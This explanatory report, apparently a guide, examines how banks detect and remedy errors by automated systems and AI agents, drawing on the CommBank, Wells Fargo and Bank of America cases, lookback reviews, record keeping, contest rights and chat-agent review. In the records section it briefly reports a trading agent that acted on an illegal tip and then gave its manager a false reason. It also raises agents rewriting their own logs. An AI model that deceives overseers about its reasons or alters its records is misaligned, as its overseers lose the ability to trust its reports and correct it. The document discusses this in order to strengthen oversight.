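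That November the bank introduced a third code to remove an error message customers saw in online banking. Nobody added the new code to the search, so the bank failed to report 53,506 deposits on time. The deposits totalled A$624.7 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2018), and 1,656 of them were linked to police investigations of money laundering syndicates.

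The bank learned of the fault from AUSTRAC. In August 2015 the bank sent the agency a report on suspicious activity that mentioned two large cash deposits. AUSTRAC looked for the separate reports the bank should have filed on those deposits, couldn't find them, and asked why. The bank then traced the cause and filed almost all the missing reports within about six weeks.

CommBank found another fault itself, but only after about 20 months. In October 2012, while merging data from two systems, it left the account type blank for 778,370 accounts. Its rules for detecting suspicious activity depended on whether an account was personal or commercial, so they didn't always raise alerts on these accounts. The bank noticed in June 2014 and finished the repair in October 2015. The court concluded that nobody can know how many transactions went unmonitored. CommBank paid a penalty of A$700 million,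 which covered both faults and several other breaches.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage refusals

When a borrower falls behind on a mortgage, the lender can offer easier terms, called a loan modification, instead of foreclosing (taking the home and selling it). Wells Fargo used software to work out who qualified. The software overstated the attorneys' fees in its calculation, so some borrowers who qualified appeared not to. In *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), borrowers who had sued said that the bank added the maximum permitted fee to the actual fee instead of using the maximum as a cap. With a fee of $1,500 and a cap of $2,000, for example, the software would have counted $3,500.

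One of them was Alicia Hernandez, who lost her New Jersey condominium to foreclosure in 2015. Three years later the bank blamed a miscalculation in a letter to her and enclosed a cheque for about $15,000.

Wells Fargo could have stopped the error much earlier. Its staff noticed the problem in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it hadn't kept anyone from getting a loan modification, according to *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), an order from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bank tried to correct the fees anyway, but didn't discover until March 2018 that the correction hadn't worked.

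Close supervision didn't expose the error either. The OCC put the bank under an order about its mortgage servicing in 2011. In 2016 the OCC reported a different error in the bank's loan decision software, which had caused about 184 wrong refusals. The bank paid a $70 million penalty, and the OCC ended the order. The fee error continued for almost two more years.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

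In 2020 Bank of America issued the prepaid debit cards that 12 US states used to pay unemployment benefits. When a cardholder reported a payment they hadn't made, the bank's staff could compare its location with the cardholder's address, look at camera footage from the cash machine, or contact the cardholder. Claims surged during the pandemic, and a significant number were fraudulent.

On 28 September 2020 Bank of America introduced an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a claim met any of them, the bank refused it without further investigation and froze the customer's account. The customer then couldn't reach the benefits in the account. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022) describes customers who went weeks or months without their benefits, and some who faced eviction.

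The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some valid claims. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would take a detailed review of each account, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian claims it had already paid, and took the money back.

Bank of America noticed one fault fairly quickly. Its systems failed to freeze the flagged accounts from early October to early December 2020, and the bank froze them later in December. But it kept relying on the filter alone until June 2021, when a federal court barred it from using the filter's results to decide Californian cardholders' claims (*Yick v. Bank of America*, 2021).

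The bank paid $100 million in fines to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC, according to JD Supra, and had to compensate customers. In August 2026 a judge let most of the claims by more than 100,000 Californians go to trial, as Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports. In *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, Perera (2026) reports the bank's argument that new evidence of benefit fraud makes it impossible to try those claims as a group. The bank had stopped separating honest customers from fraudsters, and almost six years after the filter began, the parties are still arguing over how to do it.

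A smaller, similar case involved claims that Comerica Bank and a contractor had wrongly refused card disputes. In August 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement of more than $1.9 million, according to *$1.9M+ Comerica Bank Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*. The settlement covers customers whose records showed no sign that they had committed fraud themselves.

### The three main cases side by side

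| | CommBank's missing reports | Wells Fargo's fee error | Bank of America's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The search left out a new transaction code | A formula overstated attorneys' fees | Three indicators replaced an investigation |
| Start | November 2012 | 2010 or 2011 | September 2020 |
| End | September 2015 | April 2018 | June 2021 |
| Discovery | AUSTRAC asked about two missing reports in August 2015 | Staff noticed in late 2013 but misjudged the effect, and found the error again in March 2018 | The bank knew, or should have known, from the start |
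| Number affected | 53,506 reports | About 3,200 mortgage accounts | Over 100,000 cardholders, with tens of thousands of wrong refusals in California alone |
| Checks at the time | Automated reporting, and staff who reviewed alerts about suspicious activity | An internal review, and the OCC's order until 2016 | Staff investigations at first, then only the filter for flagged claims |
| Cost | Part of a A$700 million penalty | About $77.2 million for customers | $225 million in fines, plus compensation |

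These cases are public because regulators or courts became involved, so they aren't a fair sample of automated errors. When a bank finds a fault within days and repays a small number of customers, the case rarely makes the news. Faults that nobody has found yet are missing too. The cases are good evidence of how an error can stay hidden, but they don't show how often that happens or whether software makes more lasting mistakes than staff do.

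### Why ordinary checks missed the faults

A reviewer who opened one of Wells Fargo's wrong refusals would have seen a completed calculation and a decision that followed from it. Rerunning the calculation in the same software would have given the same answer. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to work out the permitted fee from the loan programme's rules. The dispute agent's reviewers could miss an error in the same way if both they and the agent relied on a policy manual that wrongly described hotel deposits as final charges.

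The wrong refusals were also too few to stand out in a large bank's total. In November 2018 Wells Fargo put them at 870 over about eight years, or roughly two a week. Even the later figure of 3,200 accounts comes to about eight a week.

CommBank's missing reports were easy to overlook in the bank's totals, but they would have been obvious to a manager who compared large deposits with reports for the new machines alone. The bank filed more than 19 million reports of various kinds over the years the case covered, and the missing ones equal about 0.3% of that number. But they were about 95% of the reports due for large deposits at those machines. A bank with an AI agent should likewise break its figures down by type of case, merchant and version of the agent.

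Wells Fargo's 2013 review is the most worrying of these failures because staff had found the fault and then dismissed it. Whatever reasons staff had for thinking the error harmless, the bank should have tested their conclusion by recalculating old refusals with the correct fees and counting how many changed.

### Actions that never happened

CommBank's error was failing to file some reports, so reviewers could have sampled any number of the reports it did file and found nothing wrong with them.

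From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead, so it never considered them for a type of loan modification that it was supposed to offer without an application. Because the bank issued no refusals, reviewers had no decisions to reopen and borrowers had no letters to question. The bank is paying them about $2.4 million, or roughly $12,600 each.

To find omissions, a bank has to start with the events that should trigger an action and check whether it happened. AUSTRAC did this on a small scale when it used one report to look for two others. CommBank could have done it every night by comparing the cash records from its machines with the reports it had filed.

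Suppose a customer writes to the bank, "What is this $150 from a shop I've never heard of?" The dispute agent takes this for a general question and explains how to read a bank statement. It never opens a dispute, so the case isn't among the 2,000 a day from which the bank draws its sample. The customer may still have reported an error in the legal sense, and if so, the ten business days have begun. To find such cases, reviewers have to sample customers' incoming messages as well as closed disputes. A program can do simpler checks, such as whether every dispute older than ten business days has a decision or a provisional credit.

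### How a lookback review works

When a bank finds a systematic error, it needs a lookback review, which re-examines past cases to find everyone affected and put things right. Suppose the bank discovers that its dispute agent has been treating hotel deposits as final charges. The review has six steps.

1. **Find the cause.** Staff work through several wrong cases until they can explain each one. They then correct the fault and run the same cases again. If the decisions stay wrong, they have misunderstood the cause or the correction has failed, as Wells Fargo's did.
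2. **Set the dates.** The record of changes to the agent suggests a start date, and staff test it by reading hotel claims from before and after. The end date is the day new claims start to come out right, which may be later than the day somebody installed the correction.
3. **Identify everyone affected.** The search covers all customers whom the fault could have reached, including those who never complained, never received a decision or have since closed their accounts.
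4. **Recompute.** Staff apply the correct rule to the information available at the time and record what each decision should have been.
5. **Compensate.** The bank pays what it owes, along with fees, interest and other losses that the error caused.
6. **Report.** The bank tells the affected customers what happened, and tells its regulators the cause, the dates, the numbers and any remaining uncertainty.

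Wells Fargo had trouble with the second and third steps. In August 2018 it said that it had fixed the error in late 2015 and that about 625 customers had missed out on modifications, with about 400 foreclosures (AP, 2018). In November it said the error had lasted until April 2018 and raised the figures to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018).

The borrowers' lawsuit led to a settlement for 510 people who had lost their homes. Shortly after the court approved it in October 2020, the bank identified 741 more, so the original list had missed about 59% of the people who belonged on it. A bank can look for such gaps by sampling the customers its search excluded. If 299 randomly chosen files contain no error, the fault probably affected less than about 1% of that group.

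A bank can easily recompute its results when the fault is a wrong number in a formula. But Bank of America had used its filter in place of investigations, so it had no calculation to correct. Somebody would have to investigate each claim for the first time, perhaps after the camera footage was no longer available.

Compensation may cost far more than the original mistake, and a fair amount can be hard to determine. A borrower refused a modification in 2012 may have lost a house that later doubled in value. The Wells Fargo settlement used the unpaid mortgage balance as a rough measure of the loss. Each person's total compensation was meant to reach 38% of that balance, with a reduction for every six months the borrower had been behind on payments. Before any reduction, a borrower who owed $150,000 would have been due $57,000, or another $42,000 if the bank had already paid $15,000. Everyone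 received at least $14,000 from the settlement. The borrowers' expert put the first group's losses at $65 million. The bank had already paid those borrowers $15 million, and the settlement added $18.5 million before lawyers' fees.

Delay also makes people harder to find. According to the court's October 2020 order in *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, 57 of the first 510 letters came back undeliverable. After searches of several databases, 16 people still hadn't received one, and the judge ordered further efforts. Four of the 16 had died. The money for anyone still missing was to go to state unclaimed property funds, where they or their heirs could look for it.

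### Which records to keep for an AI agent

An AI agent makes a lookback review harder because the bank may not be able to repeat the original decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that trade securities. Dispute agents do different work, but they use the same kind of model and pose the same problems for anyone reconstructing a decision.

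A bank's AI agent changes over time. A company that hosts the model for the bank can update it without notice, so the version the bank tested may not be the one in use. The bank also edits the agent's instructions. An eight-year lookback could therefore cover dozens of versions, each with its own faults.

An agent may answer the same case differently even when its version hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues describe a study that ran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. The most advanced models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models repeated theirs almost every time but were only 20% to 42% accurate. If the bank reruns an old refusal and the agent now pays the claim, staff can't tell from that one run whether the model has changed or the first answer was due to chance.

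This also changes how a bank finds the affected customers. Wells Fargo's formula gave the same wrong result whenever the inputs were the same, so a program could recalculate every case. An agent might mishandle only six hotel claims out of ten. The bank would then have to compare each original decision with the correct one, because it couldn't rely on the agent's behaviour today to find the wrong ones.

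Some agents also store notes and use them in later cases. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which a trading agent reads a false headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys its shares twice over the next few days. After a loss, reviewers have to trace the belief back to the headline and forward to both purchases, and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. None of the agent designs in the survey recorded which decisions relied on which belief. If a dispute agent wrongly noted that a certain shop always delivers, it could reject honest customers' claims for months.

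The bank therefore has to save the following records when the agent makes each decision, because it may be unable to recreate them later.

| Record | Use in a lookback review |
|---|---|
| The customer's messages and the records the agent retrieved, with times | Shows what information the agent had |
| The model version, instructions and settings | Identifies the cases that ran under a faulty version |
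| Each search, entry and email | Shows what the agent did and which steps it left out |
| Stored notes, and when the agent wrote and read them | Finds later cases that relied on a false note |
| The agent's stated reasons and confidence | Gives reviewers a claim to test against the other records |
| Approvals, corrections and rejections by staff | Shows who released or changed a decision |
| Ledger entries and records from merchants or other banks | Confirms what actually happened |

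The agent's own explanation is the weakest of these records. In one experiment in the survey, a trading agent acted on an illegal tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different reason. Yet researchers record agents' reasoning far more often than the approvals for their actions. Ren and colleagues think reconstructing a decision requires five elements: inputs, reasoning, the link from an order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study they reviewed recorded three.

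The bank also has to keep the records long enough. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, although financial law may require longer. All three faults in the comparison above lasted more than six months, so a bank that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the earliest cases of each. Longer storage means holding more of customers' personal data, so the bank should restrict access to it. The bank should also prevent the agent from editing its own records, because a log the agent can rewrite is no more reliable than the agent's explanations.

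A bank can test whether its records are good enough before it needs them. Ren and colleagues propose that researchers plant known faults and measure how many of the affected decisions a review finds, and how many unaffected ones it wrongly flags. In a test copy of its system, the dispute agent's bank could plant a false note about one shop, let the agent process several thousand old disputes, and ask a team that doesn't know what the fault is to find every customer it affected.

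## How well does a customer's right to contest a decision work as a check?

A customer who thinks the dispute agent wrongly refused a $150 claim can ask for a person to review it. The reviewer then reads a closed case, as in sampling after execution, but the customer, rather than the bank, has picked it. Customers have an advantage in finding errors because they know things the bank's records may not show, such as whether they ever bought anything from the shop. This gives the reviewer evidence from outside the agent's file. But customers will only contest decisions they know about and dislike.

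In Europe, a customer's right to have a decision reviewed often depends on whether a person was involved before it was made, so a bank's choice between approval before execution and sampling afterwards also affects that right.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A bank may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The customer must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

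The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a bank can't wait for customers to object before it complies.

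The ruling doesn't settle what happens when a bank's own agent recommends a refusal and an employee signs it. The court reasoned partly that the lender generally couldn't explain another company's score. A bank, however, is responsible for explaining its own agent. Still, an employee who accepts whatever the agent recommends looks much like a lender who follows the score.

A high approval rate alone can't prove that this is happening. Better evidence would be which records the reviewers opened, how long they spent on them, and how many planted errors they rejected.

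It is also unclear whether a $150 refusal is significant enough for Article 22. The court's next major case on automated decisions was about a phone contract costing €10 a month, but nobody asked the court whether that amount was too small to be significant. A $150 refusal would more likely count as significant if it left the customer unable to pay the rent than if the customer had a large balance.

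The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. A draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that the existing rules remain in force until the EU's institutions agree on a final text.

### When a person's involvement counts

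Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary, or who can approve a refusal but not overturn it, would probably not meet these requirements.

The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which ministers can define more precisely in regulations. For the intelligence services, the Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if no person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The contrast suggests that an opportunity to intervene isn't enough for a bank, so a stop button that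 nobody presses wouldn't count as meaningful involvement.

The table applies these tests to the dispute agent, assuming that its decisions are significant enough for the rules to apply.

| Arrangement | Likely status in the EU and UK |
|---|---|
| A reviewer reads each file and can change the decision | Not solely automated |
| A reviewer approves each case without reading it | Solely automated |
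| Exception-only escalation | Flagged cases that a person properly reviews are not solely automated, but the rest are |
| Batch sign-off after reading 50 of 300 files | The other 250 are probably solely automated |
| Sampling after execution | Solely automated, including the cases in the sample |

A later review can correct a decision, but it doesn't change how the bank made it.

UK banks no longer need one of the EU's three grounds for most solely automated decisions. They still need a narrower justification if the decision uses sensitive data such as health information, which a dispute over a clinic's charge could easily involve. They also can't fully automate a significant decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for using personal data that covers crime prevention. A bank that wants software alone to freeze accounts for suspected fraud therefore needs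 a different basis.

A bank that makes solely automated decisions must tell customers about them and let customers put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the UK regulator may prioritise enforcement against systems that lack transparency or meaningful human intervention.

Under these rules, customers may lose the specific right to contest an automated decision if a person approved it before execution. At a 70% catch rate, reviewers stop 14 of the dispute agent's 20 daily errors, which leaves six customers a day with a wrong decision and possibly without that right. They can still make an ordinary complaint, but the bank would do better to offer everyone the same human review.

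### An explanation the customer can check

Customers can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know how the bank reached it. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling established what they are entitled to learn. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, a mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The Austrian court noted that the information she later received contradicted this, showing very good credit standing.

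The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in this position a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can give their view and contest the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. Sending the algorithm isn't enough, nor is a detailed account of every step. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help. A company that wants to withhold a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

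The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet with an AI agent because the agent's stated reasons are unreliable. A bank that copies them into a letter may be giving the customer a false explanation. The bank should base the letter on the records the agent retrieved and the rule that applies to them.

A specific letter also helps the customer catch errors. Suppose the agent refused the claim because it looked at a different purchase from the same shop. If the letter gives the date, amount and item, rather than just citing "evidence of a valid transaction", the customer can reply at once that this was another order. A reviewer inside the bank would have to search the source records to find the same error.

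### Stronger rights for people who apply for credit

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives loan applicants a right to human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The decision no longer has to be solely automated, so an employee's earlier approval of the decision doesn't remove the right. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a loan.

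Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not a right to human review. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. The dispute agent probably isn't on it.

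Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, concludes that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 should therefore matter mainly when a person makes the decision using the AI system's output.

Article 86 seems to be formally in force, but a customer probably can't use it against a bank until 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify credit assessment systems as high-risk start to apply. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, and the European Union's amending regulation doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. Even then, a system in use before 2 December 2027 is covered only if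 its design changes significantly after that date.

### Reasons and investigations in the US

US federal law gives bank customers several rights that help them challenge a decision, but no general right to have a person review it. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. An applicant who learns that the reason was "too many recent late payments" can check whether that is true. If the lender relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it, and will normally get an answer within 30 days. Neither right obliges the lender to reconsider its decision. Disputing the credit report also doesn't help if the report was right and the lender's AI agent misread it.

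Debit-card customers are in a stronger position because Regulation E requires the bank to investigate errors they report. If the bank finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and, on request, provide the documents it relied on. But a bank that has followed the procedure generally doesn't have to investigate again if the customer reports the same error. A customer who sees from the documents that the agent looked at the wrong purchase may therefore have to rely on the bank's goodwill, a regulator or a court.

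Some states have tried to go further. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 that would let people appeal adverse decisions on matters such as lending, with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. California's regulations on automated decisions, which have a compliance date of January 2027, include a useful test of human involvement. The person involved must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy statute, so much of what retail banks do will fall outside the regulations.

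### How many wrong decisions do customers contest?

Suppose the dispute agent refuses 200 claims a day, and 10 of its 20 daily errors are wrong refusals. If 3 of the 10 wrongly refused customers challenge the decision, along with 10 of the 190 rightly refused, reviewers have 13 challenges a day to read. At a 70% catch rate, they correct 2.1 wrong refusals a day.

Reviewing customers' challenges yields about one correction for every six reviews, while a random sample of all the agent's cases finds one error for every 143. Even if each challenge took an hour, because the reviewer had to weigh new evidence, finding an error this way would take much less reviewer time. But almost 18 of the day's 20 errors would remain, including all 10 wrong credits.

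Figures on challenges come mostly from outside banking. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that people appealed about 12% of the requests for treatment that private Medicare insurers refused in 2023. The insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often, more than two million of them should have been at least partly reversed too. The real number was probably lower, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and some appeals succeed because of new documents. Even so, if few people appeal and most appeals succeed, the process is clearly leaving errors uncorrected.

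The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received about 300,000 new complaints in the year to March 2025 and upheld roughly a third of those it resolved. Customers normally have to complain to the firm first, so most of these firms had already had a chance to fix the problem. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that its own staff will recognise a valid challenge. They may trust the automated decision too readily (automation bias) or be reluctant to overrule a colleague. The ombudsman's figures cover many kinds of firms and complaints and don't report AI decisions separately.

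The share of challenges that succeed is a poor guide to an agent's error rate. If r is the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused customers who challenge, b the share of rightly refused customers who do, and d the catch rate, then the share of challenges that succeed is

d × r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

In the example, r is 5%, a is 30% and b is about 5.3%, so 16% of challenges succeed. Now suppose the agent's wrong refusals double to 20 a day, but it writes more persuasive letters, so only 15% of the wronged customers challenge the decision. Reviewers would still get about 13 challenges a day and uphold about 17% of them. A manager who watched only the number of challenges and their success rate would see almost no change.

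### People who never complain

Some customers don't notice the mistake. A missing $150 credit is easy to overlook on a busy account, and customers may be unable to see an error in a bank's calculation. Wells Fargo's borrowers, for example, could hardly have objected to a formula the bank hadn't shown them.

Others notice but don't know that they can ask for a person, or don't think it is worth the effort. BEUC wants companies to provide explanations without waiting for a request, which seems right for refusals. A bank that mentions human review only in its privacy policy will get fewer challenges than one that puts a reply button in the refusal email. Long response times also discourage people. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a request and can take two more if the request is complex. Since 19 June 2026, companies in the UK have had to acknowledge data protection complaints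 within 30 days and then respond without undue delay, according to Stevens & Bolton. Both timetables are too slow to be much help to a customer who needs $150 for this week's rent.

The customers who complain least may also be the ones the agent treats worst. If it refuses people with poor English more often, those people may also find it harder to write a convincing challenge. Corrections would then go mostly to customers who write well, and the gap would grow. The bank therefore also has to read a sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

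Customers rarely report receiving too much, so a bank that adjusts its agent only in response to complaints will learn to avoid wrong refusals but not wrong credits. The bank could conclude that the agent has improved when it has only become more generous, including to people who make false claims.

### From one complaint to a wider search

A successful challenge can help customers who never complained, but only if the bank looks for the cause of the error. Four complaints about hotel deposits may go to four reviewers, who each correct their case as a one-off. The bank should record all challenges in one place, so that someone can see when they share a merchant, type of claim or version of the agent.

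Customers' challenges can reveal a common fault quickly once they start to arrive. Suppose an update causes 10 wrong refusals a day. If 30% of those customers object and reviewers recognise 70% of the errors, reviewers have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error among each day's refusals. But if customers take ten days to write, the bank learns of the fault after about 11 days, by which time it has wrongly refused about 110 customers. Reviewing a sample of 20 refusals and 20 credits a day would reveal the same fault in two days on average. If the update had caused wrong credits instead, the bank might receive no complaints.

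The bank also needs a rule for when a complaint starts a search. Searching after every successful challenge would mean about two searches a day in the example, mostly for one-off mistakes. As a quick test, the bank can rerun the agent several times on the disputed case and a few similar ones. If the same error keeps appearing, the bank should start a lookback review and contact everyone affected, because paying only the people who object would leave at least seven of every ten wrongly refused customers in the example without their money. If the error doesn't keep appearing, the bank should still keep the case on file, because an intermittent fault may not show up in a small test.

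## How should a bank review an AI agent's conversations with customers?

Some of an agent's mistakes never lead to a decision a customer could contest. Suppose a chat agent tells a customer that closing a savings account early costs nothing, when it costs 90 days' interest. The bank hasn't refused or paid anything, and its records show only a short, friendly conversation. To find the mistake, someone has to read the conversation and know the terms of that account.

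### Why people can't approve each reply

Customers expect to wait for the result of a disputed charge, but in a live chat they expect an answer within seconds, and on the phone even a short silence can sound like a lost connection. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that Cora, the chat assistant of the British bank NatWest, handled over 11 million customer interactions in 2024, or about 30,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight hours without a break. Many interactions contain several replies, so a minute would allow only a glance at each reply.

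Approval is more practical before the conversation starts. Staff can write the bank's standard texts on fees and have the agent insert them word for word. The bank can also list replies that the agent must not send on its own, such as an offer of compensation or an investment recommendation, and have it hand those conversations to an employee. Software can check some facts just before a reply goes out, such as whether a quoted interest rate matches the product database. People have to review the rest afterwards.

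### Mistakes that a polite transcript can hide

| Mistake | Example | What the reviewer needs besides the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about terms | The agent says that early closure is free | The terms of that account on that date |
| Unsuitable advice | The agent suggests moving emergency savings into shares | The customer's finances and needs |
| Missed complaint | The customer writes "I've explained this three times and I'm still £90 short", and the agent apologises and closes the chat | The complaints log |
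| Missed sign of vulnerability | The customer writes "My husband always dealt with this", and the agent explains how to reset a password | Earlier contacts, and any support that followed |
| Promise | The agent says that a refund will arrive by Friday | The ledger |

A bank may have to honour a promise that its AI agent makes by mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Courts elsewhere may reason differently, but a bank would be unwise to count on that.

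### Complaints and the Consumer Duty in the UK

UK rules define a complaint as any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, justified or not, that alleges the customer has suffered or may suffer financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. So the customer who is still £90 short has probably complained, even without using the word. The bank must investigate, tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service and send a final response, usually within eight weeks, or within 15 business days for most complaints about payments. These time limits apply even if the agent treated the message as a question and closed the chat.

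Low complaint numbers are weak evidence that AI agents are treating customers well, because an agent that fails to recognise complaints also reduces the number the bank records. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the ombudsman was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI when it responded to a regulator's review in early 2026. Some customers may not have known that AI was involved. The ombudsman asked for clearer expectations on record keeping, how customers reach a person, and disputes in which a customer's own AI agent has dealt with a firm's chatbot.

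The Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they succeed. It doesn't set a number of conversations to review. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), which draws on board reports and a survey of 56 firms, criticises firms that treat measures of activity as measures of customer outcomes. A chat agent produces many measures of activity, such as the share of conversations it closes without a person, which can include conversations that ended quickly because the agent gave a confident but false answer.

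One of the regulator's examples of good practice has the same limitation. A firm added in-app chat and used AI to send customers to the right team. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. These figures measure how quickly customers got help, not whether the help was correct. The firm's chatbot also looked for keywords that might indicate vulnerability and passed those cases on for priority handling. A keyword search would catch "bereavement" but could easily miss a customer who says her husband always dealt with the account. The regulator has also praised an AI tool that checks call recordings for signs of vulnerability the customer mentioned, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*.

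British regulators are applying these existing rules to AI agents instead of writing separate ones. In December 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority said that the Consumer Duty would apply to the customer-facing agents British banks were testing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The Mills Review, which examined AI's long-term effect on retail finance, concluded in July 2026 that the regulatory framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. In October, the regulator published examples of good and poor practice, including some on vulnerable customers, LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports.

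On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026), one expectation is that firms must communicate transparently.

### Deceptive statements and brokerage messages in the US

US federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it concerns something that matters to a customer's choice and is likely to mislead a customer who interprets it reasonably. Intent isn't required, so a chat agent's false answer about early closure could qualify. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial harm,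 so an error that the agent repeats is much more serious than a single slip by an employee. Reviewers can usefully ask what a reasonable customer would have understood, although the law doesn't specify how banks should review conversations.

FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, has more specific rules about when to review messages. The rules bind broker-dealers rather than banks, so they matter when an agent answers for a bank's brokerage business. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve a written message before use if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, which makes it a "retail communication". A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", and the firm can review it later, choosing which messages to read based on risk.

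A chatbot's output can count as correspondence, retail communication or institutional communication, depending on its audience and distribution (Plyler, 2025, *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*). A reply written for one investor looks like correspondence, while a standard answer sent to hundreds of people looks like a retail communication. Banks that FINRA doesn't regulate could reasonably follow the same division, approving the text an agent reuses in advance and sampling its newly written replies afterwards.

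FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, also covers AI. Plyler recommends testing AI tools regularly and continuing to monitor both prompts and outputs. McGuireWoods (2025) adds that FINRA emphasises keeping records of chatbot communications.

### From a few percent of calls to every conversation

Call centres have long used quality assurance staff to listen to a sample of calls and score them against a list of questions, such as whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern. These reviews typically cover less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026). A small sample of each employee's calls can reveal who needs training. An AI agent can give the same wrong answer in thousands of conversations, or only when a customer asks about one unusual account. A small sample may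 miss the second kind of error for months.

A language model can instead score every conversation against the same questions and flag the doubtful ones for people to review. Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reports that the British firm Reassured now uses AI to check all of its two million monthly calls, up from 12%, and people then look at the issues it flags.

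People should also read a random sample of the conversations that the scorer passed, as with exception-only escalation. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of systems in which people and AI agents work together, uses a language model only for judgements that a program can't compute from the records. Similarly, a bank's scorer could identify a promised refund, and a program could then check the ledger for it.

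### Do AI graders agree with trained reviewers?

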